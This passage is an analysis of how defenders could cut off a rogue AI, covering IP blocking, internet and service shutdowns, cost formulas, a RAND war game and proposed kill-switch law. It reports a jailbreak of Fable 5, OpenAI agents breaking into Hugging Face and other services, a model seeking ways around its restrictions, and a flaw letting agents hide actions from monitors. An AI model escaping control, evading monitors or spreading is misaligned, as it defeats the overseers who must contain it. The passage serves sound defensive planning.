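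Agents could carry an identity separate from their user's, along with the user's signed permission, as security specialists already recommend inside companies. A shop could then block an agent without locking out the customer, and ask the customer to confirm anything expensive. Adler and colleagues suggest that users could also use personhood credentials to prove that a real person stands behind an agent. Such labels would make honest agents easy to recognise, but a rogue AI would not volunteer one. The shop would therefore have to be suspicious of unlabelled automation, and would still have to detect machines that imitate people.

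Amazon has security reasons to keep agents out, but it also has a commercial one, because agents ignore the advertisements it earns money from. If governments gave large websites broad powers to exclude AI in the name of safety, some sites would probably use those powers against competitors, and the competitors' customers would be wrongly blocked.

### Blocking addresses that other people share

Even with perfect identification, blocking the AI would harm other users if defenders had to block something those users share with it. In Spain, ordinary websites have been blocked this way during football matches. A court allowed the top league, LaLiga, to have internet providers block the addresses of pirate broadcasts, and the first reports of such blocks came in February 2025. Many of those addresses belong to companies such as Cloudflare, which put large numbers of unrelated websites behind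 a single address.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measures how this blocking affected other websites from January to June 2026. OONI, a non-profit that monitors internet censorship, tested 9.2 million popular domains and found that 554,507, about 6%, were blocked at some point. Blocking 4 to 20 IP addresses often affected more than 400,000 domains within an hour. The blocked domains included sites of Amnesty International, UNICEF and the Australian Senate, as well as Australia's gambling self-exclusion register.

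How much harm a block did depended heavily on how each hosting company assigned its addresses.

| Company | Blocked addresses | Affected domains | Domains per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 1 | 18,592 | 18,592 |
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 | 226 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 | 2.7 |

The number of domains doesn't measure how many people were harmed, since some blocked sites, such as the Australian Senate's, probably had few users in Spain during a match. The total also includes some of the pirate sites that LaLiga meant to block. But OONI could detect a blocked address only if its volunteers tested it, so the true number of domains is probably higher. Cloudflare, which is in a public dispute with LaLiga, paid for part of the work, though OONI says the research was independent.

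Website owners have told a campaign group that the blocking caused them €1,825,762 in damage, and the group says it has verified more than €1.3 million of that, according to Que.es' *Tebas ha perdido* (2026). LaLiga says that piracy costs its clubs €600 million to €700 million a year. Comparing these figures could make the blocking look cheaper than it is, because the first covers only owners who filled in a form, and the second is the total loss to piracy, not just the part that blocking prevents. Pirates can move to new addresses quickly, and viewers can get around a block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country.

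LaLiga blames Cloudflare for the problem. According to La Nación's *La Liga española enfrenta a Cloudflare por piratería*, the league's president told the Associated Press that more than 35% of the piracy of its matches in Spain runs through Cloudflare's network despite thousands of formal notices. Cloudflare replied that the league was blocking tens of thousands of legitimate sites to protect its commercial interests. If the host removed the pirate sites itself, nobody would need to block the shared address. Removal by the host would also be the best way to deal with a rogue AI on a cloud company's machines, but it depends on the company's cooperation.

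Despite the criticism, the blocks returned with the new season and peaked at 550 addresses at once on 15 August 2026 (Camiña, *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, 2026). In December they were still affecting sites unrelated to football (ADSLZone, *La piratería no entiende de fronteras y nuestra respuesta tampoco*, 2026).

Italy's anti-piracy system, Piracy Shield, has had similar effects on a smaller scale. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) counts 6,712 domains that the system blocked completely as collateral damage in June 2025, when it was blocking 10,918 addresses. Researchers confirmed that 483 of those domains had nothing to do with streaming. That figure is a cautious minimum, and proving that a block hit the wrong target takes a lot of work even afterwards.

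A rule against blocking shared addresses would protect these bystanders. But pirates would then have a good reason to move to shared addresses, and so would an AI that knew about the rule.

### When the filter itself fails

Microsoft tried to avoid this kind of damage in June 2014. No-IP, an American company, let people attach a permanent name to a home computer whose internet address kept changing. Criminals were using about 18,000 such names to control malicious software. Microsoft persuaded a court to give it control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It planned to block requests for the criminals' names and pass on the rest.

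The requests for legitimate names failed too. No-IP said that Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic and that about 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers had stopped working. Microsoft admitted that customers had suffered outages and blamed a technical error. It returned the domains within days, and the companies settled in July. No-IP was an injured party, but by its figures the operation disrupted about 220 legitimate names for each malicious one. That is more than twice the ratio in the example of the 99% test, even though Microsoft had a list of the names it wanted to block. Defenders who plan to filter an AI's traffic should therefore test the filter under full load before relying on it.

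### Keeping the victims connected

In the DNSChanger case, the authorities took the victims' internet access into account before they acted. DNSChanger was malware that infected about 4 million computers and made them use name servers run by criminals. Name servers translate website names into addresses, so the criminals could send people to the wrong pages and earn money from advertisements.

The FBI and the Estonian police broke up the group in November 2011. Turning off the criminals' servers would have left infected computers unable to find websites, and their owners would have lost practically all use of the internet. A court therefore let a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, run clean replacement servers while internet providers and volunteers warned the victims. The court first set a deadline in March 2012 and later extended it to 9 July. When the consortium turned the servers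 off, more than 200,000 internet addresses were still using them.

The extra months spared most victims a sudden loss of access, and providers kept some of the remaining customers online with temporary servers of their own. The delay was safe because whoever ran the servers controlled the infected computers, and the authorities had already taken that control from the criminals. They could do something similar with an AI if its copies depended on a service that defenders could take over. Copies that made their own decisions would remain dangerous during the delay, and keeping their hosts connected would give them more time to spread.

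## What shutting down networks or AI services costs

When defenders cannot identify the AI's accounts or machines, they can cut off everybody on the network. If the AI is a hosted system, its developer can switch off the service, which affects a different group of people. Governments often shut down the internet in part or all of a country, usually to control protests, elections or conflicts, so there is some evidence of what shutdowns cost. Developers have rarely withdrawn a leading AI model, and the best-documented case lasted less than three weeks.

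### What a global internet shutdown would take

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who said a local cut-off means unplugging a cable, is much more pessimistic about a global one. He told Vox that people suggest "wild options" for stopping a rogue AI without thinking through how they would work. His paper examines three ways to shut down the internet but leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so its conclusions do not apply to hosted systems.

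One way to shut down the internet is to stop routing traffic between the roughly 200,000 separately run networks that make it up. These networks use the border gateway protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control almost all these companies simultaneously. Nobody publishes a list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the withdrawals and might reverse them automatically, and a capable AI might find other paths through smaller or private networks. If the US government could compel only American companies, it might cut the country off from the rest of the world while copies of the AI kept running on both sides.

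Another way is to stop the translation of website names into numeric addresses. That system depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations operate through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Vermeer thinks this may be the more tractable option because nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in allied countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). But many other servers keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The cables and routes would still work for anyone who knew a machine's numeric address. A program can store millions of those addresses, while few people know even one, so the AI could stay online after the public had lost access.

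The most robust method is to physically disconnect the equipment at the exchange points where networks meet and where submarine cables come ashore. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points. PeeringDB, a database of network connections, lists more than 1,000 that have more than one network attached. Submarine cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, reportedly carry over 99% of the traffic between continents.

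Much of the internet's traffic passes through a few of these sites. Vermeer expects that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. A 2016 estimate put 50% to 70% of all traffic through the data centres of a single county in Virginia. Disconnecting every exchange point, however, would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. Satellites, lines within countries and the private cables of large internet companies would still be connected. Vermeer thinks disconnecting the exchange points would probably slow global traffic without stopping it.

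Slower traffic would delay the transfer of large models most. If the only remaining link between two regions carried 10 megabits per second, the 525-gigabyte weights of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model would take almost five days to cross it, compared with 70 minutes at one gigabit per second. A nine-billion-parameter model would take an hour on the slower link. A command of a few kilobytes would still arrive in a fraction of a second, so a partial shutdown could slow copying but do very little to stop existing copies from working together.

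Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. He adds that buildings might partly block the pulse and that other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike, and he doubts that the option is viable.

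He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide. An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, to make faster local and national responses possible. Above all, he recommends preventing such an AI from spreading.

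This is the most detailed support for the claim that wide dispersal may be irreversible. But it is a preliminary study of what one country could do alone, and Vermeer says that advance coordination would open up other options. Gruetzemacher, whose response framework also includes network shutdowns, was one of its two peer reviewers, so his agreement with Vermeer about the difficulty is slightly weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

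### What national shutdowns have cost

Governments can shut down networks at home, though not worldwide, because they can give orders to the internet providers in their own country. Tanzania's government imposed a five-day blackout during the elections of October 2025. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), from the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners, counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries that year, the most since they began keeping records. The previous record was 304 in 2024, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). Of the 2025 shutdowns, 75 continued into 2026, according to The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (2026).

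These counts include blocks on single platforms as well as full blackouts. Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026), from a website that reviews virtual private networks, covers only major shutdowns and estimates their cost. It counts 212 shutdowns in 28 countries, lasting a total of 120,095 hours. Fewer than half of those hours were full blackouts. Most of the rest were blocks on social media, and in some cases the authorities only slowed connections. Top10VPN attributes $11.9 billion of the cost, or about 60%, to Russia.

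The table combines these figures with Top10VPN's totals for earlier years, some of which come from TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024*.

| Year | Major shutdowns | Countries | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 93 | 21 | $4.0 billion |
| 2021 | 50 | 21 | $5.5 billion |
| 2022 | 114 | 23 | $24.6 billion |
| 2023 | 196 | 25 | $9.1 billion |
| 2024 | 167 | 28 | $7.7 billion |
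| 2025 | 212 | 28 | $19.7 billion |

The number of shutdowns doesn't reliably indicate their cost, because shutdowns in one large economy can cost more than those in all the others. Russia accounted for about $21.6 billion of the total cost in 2022, according to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026).

Estimates like these usually start from a country's economic output. A common method, which Darrell West of the Brookings Institution used in 2016, broadly multiplies that output by the length of the shutdown and the share of the economy that depends on the internet. NetBlocks, a group that monitors outages, offers an online calculator based on this approach. The method is simple enough to apply to any country, but it has several weaknesses:

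- The share of the economy that depends on the internet is hard to define, and the result is proportional to it.
- Each hour costs the same, although a shop can survive an hour without card payments much more easily than a month.
- Some losses are only delays, because customers buy the same goods a few days later.
- Deaths, missed schooling and fear have no price in the calculation.

Top10VPN also stops counting a restriction after about a year because it assumes people have moved to other platforms by then. It therefore leaves Russia's long-running social media bans out of its later totals, which helps explain why the estimated cost fell so sharply after 2022. The assumption is reasonable for a ban on one app but would be wrong for a general shutdown, which leaves people no other platform to move to.

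Estimates of the loss depend heavily on such choices. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* puts it at about $82.9 million over 12 months, roughly one 240th of Top10VPN's figure for 2025. The Internet Society tracks fewer events, but its 23,450 hours of lost access since January 2025 are still about a fifth of Top10VPN's total, so most of the gap must come from which countries and kinds of loss each organisation includes. Each data set is useful for comparing the shutdowns within it, but neither reliably measures the total harm.

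Money is an especially poor measure of a shutdown's harm in a small place. Equatorial Guinea's government cut off the island of Annobón in July 2024 after residents complained about a construction company's use of dynamite, and the island stayed offline throughout 2025. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that banking services had shut down and emergency hospital services had stopped. Residents were running up phone bills they could not afford, because calls were their only way to communicate. Some had left the island, though the lack of internet was not the only reason to leave, since the authorities had also jailed dozens of people. A formula based on economic output would assign this blackout a tiny cost, because only a few thousand people live there and most of them are poor.

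### One day offline in a large economy

Most blackouts so far have taken place in countries or regions where people depend less on the internet than they do in the richest economies. A rough calculation for a country the size of the United States needs four assumptions:

1. The economy produces $30 trillion a year, or about $82 billion a day.
2. Online businesses account for 10% of that and lose the whole day's output.
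3. Other businesses lose between 5% and 50% of theirs, depending on how well they manage without card payments, email and cloud software.
4. Everyone makes up a third of the lost output later.

| Loss among other businesses | Output lost on the day | Loss after catching up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11.9 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 20% | $23.0 billion | $15.3 billion |
| 50% | $45.2 billion | $30.1 billion |

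In the middle case, one day offline costs more than Top10VPN's estimate for all major shutdowns worldwide in 2025, before subtracting any activity made up later. The third assumption matters most and has the least evidence, because no economy of this size has ever gone fully offline for a day.

Longer shutdowns would probably cost more per day as stocks of fuel, cash and medicine ran down. At a constant $23 billion a day, a week would cost about $161 billion. If the loss among other businesses instead rose steadily from 20% on the first day to 80% on the seventh, the week would cost about $316 billion. Food stockpiles and offline payment systems like those Gruetzemacher recommends would help most in the later days. These figures don't include deaths caused by ambulances or prescriptions failing to reach people.

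### When disconnection delays the repair

A shutdown can also hinder the work needed to end it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that infected several thousand of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. The worm did not delete files, but so many copies piled up on each machine that it became too slow to use. Many administrators disconnected their computers to protect them.

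Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analysed the worm, had repairs ready within about a day, and distributed them over the same network that the administrators were leaving. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis, who worked on this at MIT, wrote in 1989 that sites which disconnected at the first sign of trouble hurt themselves and everyone else. Those sites could not receive the repairs or report what they had learned. Some also relayed email for other organisations, whose messages got stuck. A friend of Morris had posted instructions for stopping the worm within hours of its release, but the message arrived after the crisis had passed.

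Disconnecting was reasonable because it kept the administrators' machines from catching the worm again, but they made the mistake of leaving themselves no other way to receive the repair. A government that shut down a network because of a rogue AI would need to deliver instructions and software by radio, telephone or physical media, or keep a limited network connection open for them.

Delivery by hand would be slow. Suppose two million home devices were infected, about as many as in the Kimwolf botnet, and a technician could visit and clean 20 a day. A thousand technicians would need 100 days. If officials followed Gruetzemacher's rule that no service returns until defenders have removed every copy, the network would stay down for more than three months. Most households could clean their own devices with good printed instructions, but experience with Conficker suggests that many would not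 bother.

Rushed security updates can cause outages. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures in the United States disrupted Microsoft's email, air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations. According to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), sources in banking and at the National Security Agency told Congress that organisations had pushed through too many security updates at once to close weaknesses that AI could find.

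That headline is overstated, because on this account people broke the systems while defending them against AI. The explanation may not fit every failure. Microsoft blamed a software bug from July, a temporary shortage of server capacity and rerouted traffic. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times (*‘It’s not fine’*, 2026) that nobody yet knew whether the failures had a common cause. If hurried updates caused even some of them, an emergency order to patch every machine in a country could cause some of the same damage as a shutdown.

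### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

People can lose an AI service they rely on even when the internet is working. For example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing them. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

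Amazon researchers reported that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), gave no details of the security concern.

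Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order. It said that older and weaker models, including its own and OpenAI's, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Government testers later agreed that the company's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but they had helped to negotiate the improved version. The government was responding to possible misuse by people, and nobody claimed that Fable 5 was acting on its own.

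The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts this as a 19-day suspension. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back slightly earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until those platforms restored it.

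Users lost Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model, but they kept all the company's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Most could therefore continue their work with somewhat worse results. They also had only three days to build anything around Fable 5 before the order came. If it had come after a year, more companies would have designed their products and procedures for the model, and switching would have been harder.

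Some losses continued after access returned. Subscribers got fewer days of included use than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but wrongly flags harmless programming requests more often. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company with such a check could have obeyed the order and kept serving everyone the order did not cover.

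Anthropic published no estimate of what the suspension cost its customers. The episode gives some reason to think that customers can cope with a short suspension of a new model when older ones remain available. It is weak evidence about the effects of suddenly losing every model from a provider, or a model that had been running a hospital's appointments for years.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mainly stopped its own research. In July it suspended internal use of a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions during long tasks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that the agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, and that work on customer products continued during the pause.

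The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and internally running its most capable models wherever the work involved tools, a term it defined broadly. The research model's unplanned internet access led to the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) dates that access to 2 September, while the Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September. Work resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days if the later date is correct.

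OpenAI wrote in August that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's new monitoring, a continuing expense, adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. If that computing power cost $100 million a month (an invented figure), the monitoring would add about $20 million.

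The September pause also had a security benefit. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affect its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

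These pauses show that a developer can tolerate stopping risky work for a week or two. They reveal less about how a shutdown would affect customers, who kept their products during the pauses. A developer that had to withdraw a popular model from the public would lose revenue every day and could permanently lose customers to competitors.

### How organisations cope when a shared service fails

The outages of November 2026 give some idea of what happens when a service that many organisations share stops suddenly. Microsoft's failure on 12 November lasted nearly a day, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). Users had trouble with email, Teams messaging and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at the same time. A company that planned to use email as a backup for its AI assistant, or the assistant as a backup for email, would have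 found both unreliable. The British government said the outage had affected public and private organisations in the country, but critical services kept working.

The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures after communication between its control centres failed. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all of them landed safely, partly because some radio frequencies and radar channels still worked. The halt lasted less than five hours, but airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day. The regulator cautioned that the halt did not cause every cancellation. Even so, an interruption can disrupt much more than its length suggests, because crews and aircraft end up in the wrong places.

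Aviation coped with the immediate danger because it had independent equipment and staff who knew how to use it. An organisation that replaces skilled workers with an AI service and lets the remaining staff lose practice would have neither. Buying from a second AI company helps only if that company can take on the extra customers. Each customer's backup plan can look sound but fail if they all switch on the same day. Suppose three providers can each handle 100 units of work and are each handling 80. If one fails, the other two can take on only 40 of its 80 units, so half of its customers' work can't be done.

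These were failures of email and aviation systems, and the comparison with AI is indirect. An AI outage might be easier to manage, since many people use AI for drafts and searches that can wait. It would be harder where agents act continuously and no person knows the current state of their work.

### Switching off a service compared with switching off a network

Suppose that in the same $30 trillion economy, 50 million workers use one hosted AI service that saves each of them an hour a day, worth $40. If the developer switches it off, the workers lose $2 billion a day. If they can move to another model that preserves 80% of the benefit, they lose $400 million a day.

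| Measure | Cost for one day |
|---|---|
| Switch off one AI service, with a good substitute | $0.4 billion |
| Switch off one AI service, with no substitute | $2 billion |
| Shut down the internet, in the middle case above | $23 billion |

On these assumptions, a general shutdown costs about 12 times as much as losing the AI service when users have no substitute, and about 58 times as much when they have one. A general shutdown also cuts off the AI service and every online substitute, so the AI's users lose at least as much as they would if the developer switched it off.

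The network shutdown is also less likely to work. A developer that controls every machine running its model can certainly stop the model, but not the effects of what it has already done. Vermeer doubts that anyone could shut down the whole internet, or that doing so would stop a capable AI. Suppose officials believe that a rogue AI will cause $300 billion of damage unless they stop it, in line with Amodei's estimate of hundreds of billions. A week-long shutdown costing $161 billion would be worth it only if it had at least a 54% chance of preventing all that damage. If the shutdown cost $316 billion, it would not be worth it even if it were certain to work. Only a much larger threat, such as one to millions of lives, could justify the more expensive shutdown.

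The gap in cost between shutting down an AI service and shutting down the internet could shrink as people hand more work to AI. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that DXC Technology will build it into systems that banks and airlines rely on. If one service eventually did 20% of the work in the $30 trillion economy and had no substitute, switching it off would cost about $16 billion a day, or 70% of the cost of shutting down the internet in the middle case.

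## Whether anyone would order a cut-off in time

Officials usually have to decide whether to order a cut-off before anyone is sure that an AI is to blame. If they act on suspicion, they may disconnect millions of people needlessly, but the AI may have spread by the time they have proof.

### When a cut-off is worth its cost

A cut-off is worth ordering when

p × L × e > C.

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, L is the loss if nobody acts, e is the share of that loss the cut-off would prevent, and C is the cost of the cut-off, whether or not the threat is real. Gruetzemacher also wants officials to weigh the threatened damage against the cost of the response. The formula adds e because a response can fail.

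Suppose L is $500 billion, which fits Amodei's warning of damage in the hundreds of billions. Suppose also that a network shutdown would prevent 30% of the loss and cost $50 billion, roughly what two days offline would cost an economy the size of the United States. If the threat is real, the shutdown prevents $150 billion in losses, so officials should order it if p is above 50/150, or one third. If p is 25%, the shutdown would prevent an expected $37.5 billion in losses, which is less than its $50 billion cost.

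A much weaker suspicion can justify switching off a single hosted system than shutting down a network. If the system's developer could stop it for ten days at a cost of $4 billion, and doing so would prevent 90% of the same loss, p would only have to exceed 4/450, or just under 1%.

### What waiting does to the decision

If the threat is real, investigators find more evidence each day, so p rises. Meanwhile the AI spreads and e falls. The table keeps L at $500 billion and C at $50 billion, and uses invented values for p and e.

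| Day | Chance the threat is real (p) | Share of loss prevented (e) | Lowest p that justifies a cut-off | Expected gain from ordering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 17% | −$20 billion |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 22% | $17.5 billion |
| 7 | 60% | 30% | 33% | $40 billion |
| 14 | 90% | 10% | 100% | −$5 billion |

By day 14 the officials are nearly certain, but the cut-off is no longer worth ordering. They may also not know which day it is, because the count starts when the AI begins to spread. The developers in the 2026 incidents took between ten days and several months to notice what their models had done.

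Waiting can still be the right choice. The formula compares a cut-off now with no cut-off, but officials can often investigate for another day. Suppose one more day would settle whether the threat is real, but e would fall from 60% to 40%. If p is 20%, acting at once has an expected gain of $10 billion and waiting has one of $30 billion, because four times out of five the officials avoid a needless shutdown. If p is 50%, acting at once is better, by $100 billion to $75 billion. The expected gains are equal when p is one third, although an immediate cut-off becomes better than no cut-off at 17%.

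Officials may wait longer than these calculations justify, because a needless shutdown causes visible damage that people can trace to whoever ordered it, while nobody can prove that a successful one prevented a disaster.

### What money leaves out

Both L and C should include deaths. Suppose officials value each life at $10 million, another invented figure. If the AI would kill 100,000 people, L rises by $1 trillion and the threshold for the $50 billion shutdown falls from 33% to 11%. If the shutdown itself would kill 2,000 people, for example because ambulances arrive late, C rises by $20 billion and the threshold goes back up to 16%.

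An irreversible loss of control is harder to include. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

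The formula suits the bounded degree, where L is large but finite. If officials treated extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero would justify any shutdown, and they could never reconnect anything. They would instead have to decide how large a risk of permanent disaster to accept, and they could not derive that limit from a cost estimate. People can reverse most of a mistaken shutdown within days, which is a reason to act somewhat earlier than the financial costs alone would justify.

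### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has asked officials and analysts to role-play such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as members of the National Security Council committee that advises the president in a crisis.

Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior principals from the US government, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied between groups, with only one current or former official in the third and no analysts in the fourth.

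In the first of two turns, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

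The players' choices depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread |

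The players considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a suspect data centre is the most useful of these against an AI, because officials can do it before they know p. Fear of further attacks also made the players more willing to take aggressive and disruptive steps.

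Players in all four runs doubted that the government could shut down machines on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. By the second turn, they were considering options from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response to an AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible.

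Role-played exercises are good at revealing questions that planners have forgotten to ask, and RAND designed this one mainly for that purpose. They are much weaker evidence of what a real government would do. The players risked nothing, and the scenario skipped the week in which a real committee would have had to decide whether to keep waiting. In the first turn the players had to judge who was responsible, but by the second they had been told. Smith and colleagues do not report how many groups would have ordered a shutdown or how quickly. Vermeer, one of the report's four authors, also wrote RAND's study of global shutdowns, so the pessimism of the two reports is not entirely independent.

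RAND plans further runs, some of which may let players identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those with the first four runs would show whether players then decide sooner or find other reasons to wait.

### Blaming AI for the outages of November 2026

The US government faced a milder version of the attribution problem during the outages of November 2026, which began with Microsoft's email and air traffic control. On November 16, JPMorgan Chase's online banking and United Airlines both had trouble. That day, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News with "98% certainty" that the country was not seeing a cyberattack, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026).

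But Mullin also passed on a theory that superintelligence might be responsible. An unnamed technology expert had told him that AI programs were writing and correcting their own code, and that the effects were overwhelming older systems. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense". Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he gave no technical evidence and did not identify any AI program.

The investigations pointed to ordinary faults. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) lists a router installation in the air traffic case, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. It adds that neither officials nor the companies reported evidence of malicious AI.

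Even the router failure took a long time to explain. On 30 November, 17 days after the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights, the contractor L3Harris said that two types of router had proved incompatible after an upgrade from copper to fibre, and that the resulting flood of messages had overwhelmed the network. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sold the equipment, still disputed the blame, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. These investigators knew where the equipment was and nothing was trying to deceive them, so finding an AI that concealed its activity would presumably take longer.

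AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the failures. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified on 18 November that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) also cites unnamed sources who linked most of them to hurried efforts to patch weaknesses using AI. "AI caused the outages" could therefore mean that a rogue AI attacked, that an authorised AI made a faulty change, or that people rushed out repairs. A cut-off might stop a rogue AI, but it would not reverse a faulty change, and it would take a tool away from defenders who are patching with AI.

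Acting on Mullin's theory would have been a mistake. His 98% estimate left a 2% chance of a cyberattack of any kind. Even if any such attack had been certain to come from a rogue AI threatening $500 billion of damage, a cut-off that prevented 30% of the loss would have had an expected benefit of at most $3 billion. There was also no single service to switch off, because nobody had named a suspect system.

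Mullin ordered nothing, and he presented the idea as someone else's. But he repeated an unsupported theory on national television the day he heard it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give his office the power to order a shutdown. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report its findings by 1 December. Such a team would be a useful check on unsupported theories, and it could report much sooner if it already existed when the next outage began.

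### Who may give the order

American officials would have to rely on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communications after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how far that power reaches the internet, and a rogue AI with no country behind it might not count as a threat of war. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer that breaks its terms, but it must first find out what the customer is running.

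The AI Kill Switch Act would create a more suitable power over developers. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage without anyone intending it. The secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the intelligence director, and then order a response proportionate to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

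The bill also partly accounts for people who depend on the AI. Developers might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would lower C and make an early order easier to justify.

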